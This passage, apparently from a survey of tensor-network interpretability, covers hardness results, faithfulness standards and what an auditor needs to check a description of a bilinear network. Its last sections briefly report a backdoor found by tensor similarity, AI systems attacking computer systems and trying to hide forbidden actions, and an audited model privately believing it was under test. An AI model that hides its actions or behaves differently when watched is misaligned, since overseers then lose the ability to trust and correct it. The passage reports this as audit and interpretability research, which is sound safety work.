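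Physicists usually approximate instead, storing the intermediate tensor as a matrix product state and dropping small singular values after each row. This keeps the computation manageable but gives no useful guarantee of accuracy. Positive and negative entries can nearly cancel in the final sum, so an error that was tiny compared with the intermediate tensor may be larger than the result. No other approximation can avoid the problem in every case, because estimating a formula's number of solutions within a factor of two would show whether it has any, and deciding that is NP-hard.

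*Contracting projected entangled pair states is average-case hard* (2018) extends the hardness result to random grids, so the hard cases are not all rare exceptions. A kind of canonical form makes grids easier to handle, but *Nonstabilizerness of quantum tensor network states is intractable in two dimensions* (2026) notes that computing local averages can still be as hard as simulating a quantum computer.

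The best solution is to avoid such networks. Stacked bilinear layers form a tree, but comparing two stacks joins their trees at the leaves, which creates loops. Because the trees have the same shape, these loops can be contracted one layer at a time, so the Gram recursion needs only one small matrix. Full symmetrisation would join the leaves in every possible order, and most of those orders can't be contracted this way.

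### Dependence between distant inputs

Even though a chain has no loops, analyzing it exactly takes too much computation if its bonds have to be wide. For example, consider the function that checks whether the last ten of twenty bits repeat the first ten. With the bits in order, the chain's middle bond needs dimension 2^10, or 1,024, because it must distinguish every possible setting of the first ten bits.

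Suppose a function of 20 bits equals 1 when the first ten bits match the last ten, and 0 otherwise. We arrange its values as a matrix, with a row for each setting of the first ten bits and a column for each setting of the last ten. This is the $1{,}024 \times 1{,}024$ identity matrix, which has rank 1,024, so the middle link of the exact chain needs a bond dimension of 1,024. The chain stores 2,796,200 numbers, more than twice the 1,048,576 in the full table.

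Now we put each bit next to its copy, in the order $x_1, x_{11}, x_2, x_{12}$ and so on. Each pair contributes the factor

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 - x_i & x_i \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 - x_{i+10} \\ x_{i+10} \end{pmatrix},$$

which is 1 if the two bits agree and 0 if they don't. The links within pairs have dimension 2 and the links between pairs have dimension 1. The new chain stores 80 numbers.

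A good order can therefore save an exponential amount of work, but we have to find it first. Twenty variables have about $10^{18}$ different orders, even if we count an order and its reverse as one. Alexander and colleagues' algorithm, which groups correlated features, recovered only part of the accuracy lost to shuffling. Pairwise correlations can reveal copied bits, but not a bit that records whether two other random bits differ.

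There may be no good way to order an image's pixels in a line. For a $28 \times 28$ image, a cut in the middle of any ordering separates at least 28 pairs of neighbouring pixels. If each pair contributed one independent bit of dependence, the bond dimension would have to be $2^{28}$, or about 268 million. Real images require a smaller bond dimension, and Stoudenmire and Schwab needed only 120 to classify shrunken images of digits with an error below 1%.

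A computation that takes a transformer little compute can be far too large to write as a chain, because tokens in a text can depend on others far away. Suppose a passage of ten tokens appears twice in a text, and the vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. A chain that checks the repetition has to carry the whole passage along, which requires a bond dimension of $4{,}096^{10}$, about $10^{36}$. No fixed reordering of the tokens solves this, because the repetition can start anywhere. A transformer can continue the passage with an induction head, which looks up the earlier occurrence instead.

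### The shortest decomposition

The weights of a bilinear layer give a CP decomposition with one term for each hidden unit. A natural question is how many hidden units the layer really needs. Take a layer that multiplies two complex numbers, $a + bi$ and $c + di$. Its outputs are $ac - bd$ and $ad + bc$, which seem to require four products. Three are enough:

$$p = ac, \qquad q = bd, \qquad r = (a + b)(c + d).$$

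The outputs are then $p - q$ and $r - p - q$.

The CP rank of a layer's tensor is the smallest number of outer products that sum to it. Hillar and Lim (2009), in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*, show that computing this rank is NP-hard for tensors with just three indices, and so is finding the best approximation by a single outer product. For a matrix, an SVD solves both problems quickly.

In practice, people choose the number of terms by trial and error, but a best approximation with that many terms may not exist. The two-term approximation to the sum of twenty bits was an example. De Silva and Lim proved in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* that a randomly chosen three-index tensor has a positive probability of having no best rank-2 approximation. Changing how we measure the error doesn't remove the problem. Even a tensor with exactly low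 rank can lose its best approximation after a small change, such as noise from training.

Interpretability researchers could mistake the huge, nearly cancelling terms from such a fit for the most important parts of the layer, although the sizes of these terms depend mainly on when the program stopped. According to Tarasov and colleagues, researchers often require the factors to be non-negative, perpendicular or sparse, partly to make the fit more stable.

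A safer option is to work with matrices, as Pearce and colleagues do with interaction matrices, or to truncate tensor chains and trees with SVDs. These methods always give an answer with controlled error, but the directions they find can blend several concepts.

### Degree

Every bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so 12 layers give degree $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. Bilinear attention raises the degree faster, multiplying it by 5. A transformer block with bilinear attention and a bilinear layer therefore has degree $5 \times 2 = 10$, and 12 blocks have degree $10^{12}$.

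Even shallow networks have too many terms to list. The three-layer digit classifier in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* computes a polynomial of degree 8 in 1,024 input pixels, which allows about $3 \times 10^{19}$ different terms for each digit.

Low-rank structure in the trained weights can greatly reduce the number of terms. This network's effective dimension, excluding the constant input, was about 14 at every layer. A polynomial of degree 8 in 14 variables has at most 319,770 terms, which a computer can easily list, though a person couldn't read them all. But an effective dimension only summarizes how the weights are distributed, and the remaining directions may still matter. With 12 layers, even 14 variables would allow about $4 \times 10^{39}$ terms.

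Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran into this problem in 2022 when it tried to split ordinary language models into terms by order. It never published the work, but Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe it in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Greenblatt studied how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. First-order terms described the effects of individual words on the prediction, second-order terms the effects of pairs, and so on. A text of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs but about 75 million groups of five. By the fifth order, the tensor expressions had become very hard to compute efficiently, even with code written for the purpose.

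The terms Greenblatt could compute were also hard to understand. The models combined many small heuristics, such as paying slightly more attention to capitalised words. Higher-order terms then corrected the sums of the lower-order ones. Greenblatt found no obvious way to reproduce the models' predictions except by training another model.

The method worked better on language models built from polynomials, which made some of the decompositions easier, but there are no published figures for how much better. Polynomials can make the terms exact, but not few or simple, and Greenblatt now thinks this kind of expansion is probably not the right way to describe what models do. The choice between "is" and "was" was a demanding test, though. Greenblatt picked it because it accounts for a fairly large part of the models' loss, whereas many interpretability studies pick behaviours that look easy to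 explain.

The Gram recursion and ODT never write out the high-degree polynomial, so the compute they need grows only linearly with depth, even though the number of terms in the polynomial grows much faster.

### Which questions stay cheap?

In the table below, $L$ is the number of layers and $h$ is their width, with about as many hidden units as inputs. Inputs to the single layer have length one.

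| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| How similar are two deep bilinear networks? | time about $L h^3$ |
| Which directions contribute most to the global tensor? | time about $L h^4$, memory about $h^3$ |
| How large can one layer's output be in a chosen direction? | eigenvalues of one matrix |
| How large can one layer's output be in any direction? | NP-hard |
| Can the output of a two-layer network ever be negative? | NP-hard |
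| What is the smallest output of a chain with bond dimension 2? | NP-hard |

The first two questions concern sums over the whole tensor, which we can compute piece by piece. The last three concern worst-case inputs, and exact methods for these fail with as few as two layers. For one layer and one output, the smallest eigenvalue shows whether the output can be negative. Two layers can represent any polynomial whose terms all have degree four, and Hillar and Lim prove that deciding whether such a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard.

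Chains show the contrast between sums and extremes most clearly. Sidiropoulos, Karakasis and Konar (2022), in *Minimizing low-rank models of high-order tensors*, start from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers $w_1, \dots, w_N$ can be split into two groups with equal sums. Let the bit $x_n$ record which group $w_n$ belongs to, and define

$$f(x) = e^{2\sum_n w_n x_n} + e^{2\sum_n w_n (1 - x_n)}.$$

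If the groups have sums $A$ and $B$, then $f = e^{2A} + e^{2B}$. Since $A + B$ is fixed, $f$ is smallest when $A$ and $B$ are as close as possible. Finding the minimum of $f$ therefore tells us whether an equal split exists, and deciding that is an NP-complete problem.

Yet $f$ is a chain with bond dimension 2, because each of its two terms is a product with one factor for each bit. Its average over all $2^N$ inputs is simply

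$$\frac{2}{2^N} \prod_n \left(1 + e^{2w_n}\right).$$

We can compute an average by adding up all the settings of the first few bits and carrying only the total forward. But we can't tell which of those settings to keep when looking for a minimum, because the best choice depends on the later bits.

An approximate answer may be much easier to find. The partition problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits, so the hard part is telling apart sums that are almost equal. Sidiropoulos and colleagues also developed gradient-based searches that decoded error-correcting codes very well. But a search that finds no bad input doesn't prove that none exists.

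### Complete lists of mechanisms

Leading directions give only a partial explanation, and finding the rest is much harder. One could define a mechanism as an eigenvector of the layer's tensor, meaning an input direction that the layer maps to a multiple of itself. A matrix of width $h$ with distinct eigenvalues has at most $h$ eigenvector directions, but a typical tensor with three indices can have exponentially many, if we include complex ones. Hillar and Lim show that listing the real ones is #P-hard.

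One could instead look for the shortest list of components that reproduces the layer, but that again requires finding the CP rank. The network also might not use the shortest list. For example, it might multiply complex numbers with four products even though three are enough. Similarly, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a language model's weights into components that matter on only some inputs, acknowledges that a short description of the parameters used on an input is only a proxy for a short description of the computation.

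### How large are the models analysed so far?

By late 2026, published work had applied each kind of analysis to models of at least the following sizes.

| Analysis | Largest model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring the weight matrices | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | *Multiverse Computing CompactifAI* |
| Interactions between features of activations | Gemma 2, about 2 billion parameters | Koromilas and colleagues |
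| A linear map for each input | Phi-1.5, about 1.3 billion parameters | Atad and colleagues |
| Eigenvectors of single bilinear layers | language model, 335 million parameters | Pearce and colleagues |
| Comparing whole networks | two-layer transformer, 2.9 million parameters | Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues |
| Ranking directions across a whole network | three-layer digit classifier, under 1 million parameters | *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* |
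| Replacing a network with a chain | 400-pixel image classifier, about 300,000 parameters | Pareja Monturiol and colleagues |

The largest-scale analyses reach useful model sizes by leaving out the nonlinear steps, the model's own weights, or all inputs but one. Analyses that try to describe a network's whole function have used models thousands of times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B.

Limits on computing resources explain only part of this gap. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* identifies memory as the main bottleneck of ODT for wide networks. At a width of 4,096, the same as Llama 3.1 8B, one layer's tensor would have about 69 billion entries and take up 275 GB at 32-bit precision, which a large server can hold. Comparing two networks of that width would need Gram matrices of only 17 million entries. If someone trained a purely bilinear network that wide, ODT and the comparison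 would probably both be feasible, but there would still be no efficient general method for finding the network's worst-case input or a complete list of its mechanisms.

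## Are tensor descriptions faithful, and could an auditor check them?

A description can predict every output of a network correctly and still be wrong about how the network computes them. For instance, squaring two inputs and then multiplying them gives the same result as multiplying them first and then squaring the product.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, distinguish three standards of faithfulness:

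| Standard | What the description has to match |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | the network's outputs |
| Explanatory | the intermediate values at each layer, for a stated distribution of inputs |
| Compositional | the function of every component it explains |

To meet the compositional standard, a description must contain enough detail to rebuild each component's function within a chosen error. This rules out empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which fits any component.

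Gauderis and colleagues argue that a description that meets this standard also meets the other two. That is true if the allowed error is zero. Otherwise, small errors in the parts can compound into a large error in the whole. Suppose each layer squares a number, and our description of each layer gives a result 1% too high. After three layers, the description is about 7% too high, because squaring roughly doubles a small relative error. After 12 layers, it is too high by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{17}$. An auditor therefore has to check the combined description as well as its parts.

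### The shortest description within a set error

Gauderis and colleagues treat interpretation as a kind of compression. If $L$ is a length in bits, then

$$L(\text{function}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{function} \mid \text{explanation}).$$

The first term on the right measures the complexity of the explanation, and the second measures its unfaithfulness as the number of extra bits needed to correct it. Statisticians use the same principle, called minimum description length, to choose between models of noisy data. Here the true function is known, so Gauderis and colleagues propose fixing the largest acceptable error and looking for the shortest explanation that stays within it.

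A short description can still be hard to understand. The paper therefore divides complexity into the number of bits needed to write down the parts and their connections, which a program can calculate, and the number needed to relate each part to human concepts, which depends on the reader. Compressing the parts improves the explanation only if it reduces the first number by more than it increases the second. In practice, researchers compress the parts and hope to find familiar concepts. The paper calls this hope "explanatory optimism" and presents it as a conjecture.

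The only worked example is an invented linear classifier that identifies two animals and two colours from 64 inputs. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire in the diagram takes 16. Describing the classifier as a single $4 \times 64$ matrix takes 2,096 bits. Passing half of the inputs through a bottleneck of four numbers reduces this to 1,824. Removing an unused connection from the bottleneck to the colour scores reduces it to 1,744 and separates the two tasks.

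But a much shorter description is possible. After the last step, 32 inputs determine the animal scores and the other 32 determine the colour scores, so two $2 \times 32$ matrices, which take 1,136 bits, are enough. This description omits the bottleneck, so it isn't faithful to a model that computes one. If only the outputs have to match, the shortest description can leave out part of the mechanism.

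The paper doesn't test its proposal on a trained network. It suggests tensor networks could make such tests practical, because one can efficiently calculate a description's error and size. ODT, the algorithm that ranks directions across a whole network, already does something similar on a trained digit classifier, but it counts dimensions instead of bits.

### Exactness does not explain anything

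An exact tensor description is faithful by construction, but so are the original weights. For one output direction of a bilinear layer with 512 inputs, the symmetric interaction matrix has 131,328 independent entries. Its eigenvalues and eigenvectors contain the same information, and a person could not make sense of all of it in either form.

People start to understand a tensor description by dropping terms or naming them, and both steps can introduce errors. We can calculate how much the dropped terms matter, but not whether a name is right. For example, when Pearce and colleagues identify a direction with negation, they make a claim about language that they can test only on examples.

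Dropping the smallest terms can also keep the wrong ones, because a large weight may have no role in normal use. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies this problem in a one-layer transformer. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions, and the weights can strongly connect two features that never occur together in real text. Anthropic researchers had earlier seen many such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens.

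Turner and colleagues hope to identify and remove these interference weights, leaving only the circuits that training was meant to produce. The simpler model could be much easier to understand. But an unusual input might activate both features at once, and the connection would then affect the output, so an auditor looking for hidden weaknesses would want to keep it in the description.

### Several exact descriptions of one function

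The small tensors of a matrix product state are not unique, because of gauge freedom. A canonical form fixes them by convention, but the convention may not produce anything meaningful. In the chain that adds twenty bits, the middle link originally carries the number 1 and the subtotal $a$ of the first ten bits. The canonical form requires perpendicular quantities, so it carries multiples of $a + c$ and $a - c$ instead, where $c = \sqrt{27.5} \approx 5.24$. If $b$ is the sum of the last ten bits, the chain then computes

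$$a + b = \frac{(a+c)(b+c) - (a-c)(b-c)}{2c}.$$

This is exact, and the two quantities are unique up to scale, but nobody would explain addition this way.

A CP decomposition doesn't need perpendicular vectors, and its terms are often unique. The mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977 that $R$ terms with three indices are unique, apart from order and scale, if

$$k_A + k_B + k_C \ge 2R + 2.$$

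Here $k_A$ is the largest number such that any $k_A$ of the vectors for the first index are linearly independent, and $k_B$ and $k_C$ are defined the same way for the other two indices. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

For example, one output can be a sum of squares in more than one way:

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 = \tfrac12 (x_1 + x_2)^2 + \tfrac12 (x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

With a single output, $k_C$ is at most 1, so a decomposition with two or more terms can't meet Kruskal's condition. If the layer also computes $x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$, all three numbers are 2. This meets the condition exactly, so the only two-term decomposition that gives both outputs uses the squares of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

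The condition does not guarantee unique CP terms for the bilinear layers that Pearce and colleagues trained on children's stories. With 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, the left side is at most 1,536, while the right side is 4,098. Even when a layer's CP terms are unique, a different layer can compute the same function with other terms. For example, $x_1 x_2$ can also be written as a difference of two squares.

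One reply is that a description should give the subspace the terms span rather than the individual terms. Every version of the counting chain with a bond dimension of 2 carries two combinations of 1 and $a$, and these always span the same space. Quadratic autoencoders also recover similar subspaces more reliably than individual features. Knowing the subspace can be enough for some questions. For example, an auditor can test whether a medical model uses a patient's age by checking whether the direction for age overlaps with the subspace, without naming anything else in it.

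Another option is to describe the whole function, which stays the same when the gauge changes, although the function alone doesn't determine the steps used to compute it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also point out that the element-wise products in a bilinear network, together with the fixed meanings of its inputs and outputs, remove much of the gauge freedom inside it. Rotating the hidden units, for example, would change their products.

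### When are two interpretations equivalent?

Sun and Toneva accept that a network can have several valid interpretations at different levels of detail. Under their definitions, a circuit is even a trivial interpretation of itself. They propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their test assesses whether two networks share an interpretation, without anyone having to write that interpretation down. It makes variants of one network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour in question, then compares the variants' hidden activations with those of the second network. If the second network resembles the variants as closely as they resemble each other, the two networks probably share an interpretation.

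To check this, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of them sort the numbers, and two count duplicates. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. They also tested language models on choosing the right name to complete a sentence. The average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

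The test can distinguish networks that give nearly the same outputs, which a comparison of functions can't do reliably. It also allows linear maps between the two sets of activations, so a change of gauge should matter little. But unlike tensor similarity, it depends on the chosen inputs, and someone must first identify the irrelevant components. A high score on one task gives no information about the networks' behaviour on another.

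### What an auditor would need

An outside auditor could check a tensor description with four things:

- the weights of the model in use, not those of a converted copy
- the truncated description, in a form that a program can compare with the weights
- the claimed error and the inputs it covers
- code for repeating the calculation.

The auditor wouldn't have to trust the method that found the description. Finding the best CP approximation is NP-hard, but checking a proposed one is easy. For one output of a bilinear layer, we subtract the description's interaction matrix from the true one and calculate the eigenvalues of the difference. With 512 inputs, this takes less than a second. For two deep bilinear networks $A$ and $B$ with the same number of layers, the Gram recursion gives all three terms of

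$$\lVert A - B \rVert^2 = \langle A, A\rangle - 2\langle A, B\rangle + \langle B, B\rangle.$$

Pearce and colleagues come close to meeting these requirements for their own models. They used fixed random seeds, published their code, and promised to share their larger models and an interactive demonstration, so others can repeat the calculations. But repeating a calculation doesn't show that they interpreted an eigenvector correctly, so an auditor would need to test those interpretations separately.

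Getting the weights may be the hardest part. Leading AI companies usually keep them secret, so an auditor would need the company's permission and would have to confirm that the model being audited is the one the public uses. Some checks need more than the current weights. For instance, the experiment that detected a backdoor with tensor similarity relied on copies of the network from before the attack.

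### Average error and worst-case error

An error is hard to interpret unless we know which inputs it covers. Let $E$ be the part of an interaction matrix that a description leaves out. On Gaussian inputs, the average squared error is $2\lVert E \rVert^2 + (\mathrm{Tr}\,E)^2$, the same formula used to compare two layers. For inputs of a fixed length, the worst error depends only on the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $E$. The table compares two descriptions of a layer with 512 inputs. The last column is for inputs with a squared length of 512, which is typical of the Gaussian inputs.

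| Eigenvalues left out | Typical error (root mean square) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 of 0.01 and 200 of −0.01 | 0.28 | 5.1 |
| one of 0.2 | 0.35 | 102.4 |

The typical errors are similar, but the second description can be wrong by 20 times as much.

A high tensor similarity score doesn't rule out large errors on particular inputs, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues claim too much when they write that tensor similarity turns verifying faithfulness into a solved algebraic problem.

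In an extended abstract about creative systems, Gauderis and colleagues argue that faithfulness must extend beyond a system's training data, because creativity depends on generalising. An auditor has a similar reason to ask for more than good average faithfulness on familiar data, since dangerous behaviour may appear only on unfamiliar inputs.

### Proving accuracy from an explanation

An explanation can also help prove that a model performs well. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for small transformers that use one attention layer to find the largest of several numbers. We can always prove such a model's accuracy by running it on every input, but four numbers from 0 to 63 already give about 16.8 million inputs. Understanding the model allows a shorter proof that covers many inputs at once.

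*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, which Wu and colleagues and Jaburi and colleagues have also worked on. A program called a verifier takes the model's weights and the explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. If the explanation is poor, the guarantee still holds, but either it is weak or its proof is long. Gross and colleagues found that the strength of the guarantee can therefore be used to measure how faithful the explanation is.

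The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Suppose an explanation leaves out 400 small terms with no pattern, each between −0.01 and 0.01. The terms will usually almost cancel, but a proof that bounds each one separately has to allow for a total error of 4. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases. They also couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof that covers what attention copies to the output. The proofs led to no new insights about the model.

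Neither Pearce and colleagues nor Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove a minimum accuracy for their bilinear networks. A single bilinear layer seems well suited to it, though. Suppose we describe a digit classifier by ten eigenvectors for each digit, and let $\delta_i$ be the largest eigenvalue we dropped for digit $i$, in absolute value. If the description scores digit $i$ above every other digit $j$ by more than

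$$(\delta_i + \delta_j)\,\lVert x \rVert^2,$$

then the full network must also choose $i$. Counting the test images that pass this check with the right label gives a proven minimum for the network's accuracy on those images. With 512 inputs and 512 hidden units, the check takes about a tenth as many multiplications per image as running the network.

Structureless errors are also less of a problem here. Eigenvectors are perpendicular, so an input can't point fully along all of them. For an input of length 1, dropping 400 eigenvalues of size 0.01 can change a score by at most 0.01, even though they sum to 4. The advantage would shrink in deeper networks, where errors from one layer pass through the next. Images with a narrow margin would fail the check even if the network classifies them correctly.

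### Proofs about attention heads

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about a model's mechanisms instead of its accuracy. For a given text, they try to prove that an attention head still gives the most weight to the same token after any change of up to $\varepsilon$ to each entry of the text's token vectors.

Before softmax, an attention score is a product of two linear maps, so the method can track it exactly as a quadratic function of the changes. Softmax never changes which score is largest, so the proof can skip it. GPT-2 normalises its vectors before computing the scores, which adds an error term.

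Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that attend to repeated words. With $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, Zhang and colleagues could certify one head on all 60 test sentences but the other on only one sentence. They argue that inspecting single inputs would miss this difference. However, it would have shown part of the difference, because the second head attended to the expected word in only 36 of the original sentences, compared with 60 for the first.

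The guarantees cover only very small changes. By the paper's calibration, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token. A certified neighbourhood that small contains no other real sentence, so the proof doesn't show what the head does when someone changes a word.

For several layers, the main experiments use an error estimate from samples, multiplied by 1.5 or 2 for safety, instead of a provable limit on the error. Zhang and colleagues found no counterexample in 450 tests. These results are encouraging, but an auditor should not count them as proofs.

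### The case for reading activations instead

Some leading research groups have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team reports that complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have proved difficult. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team.

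Lindsey gives practical reasons. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their outputs may reveal less. Models in use now have these problems, and none of them comes with an exact tensor description.

Lindsey considers translating activations into text more tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, which trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped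 reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

This is more useful to an auditor today than an exact account of a small digit classifier. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, so the second model could recover the activation from wording that misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. Each description also covers only one activation on one input, so it can't rule out behaviour on inputs nobody has tried.

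Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) remain optimistic about explaining the mechanisms of standard models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, they argue that individual neurons in ordinary gated layers are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. If this holds widely, people may not need bilinear layers to find readable components. Without those layers, though, they would still lack a fixed table of how the components interact, so they couldn't use the simple eigenvalue check on what a description leaves out.
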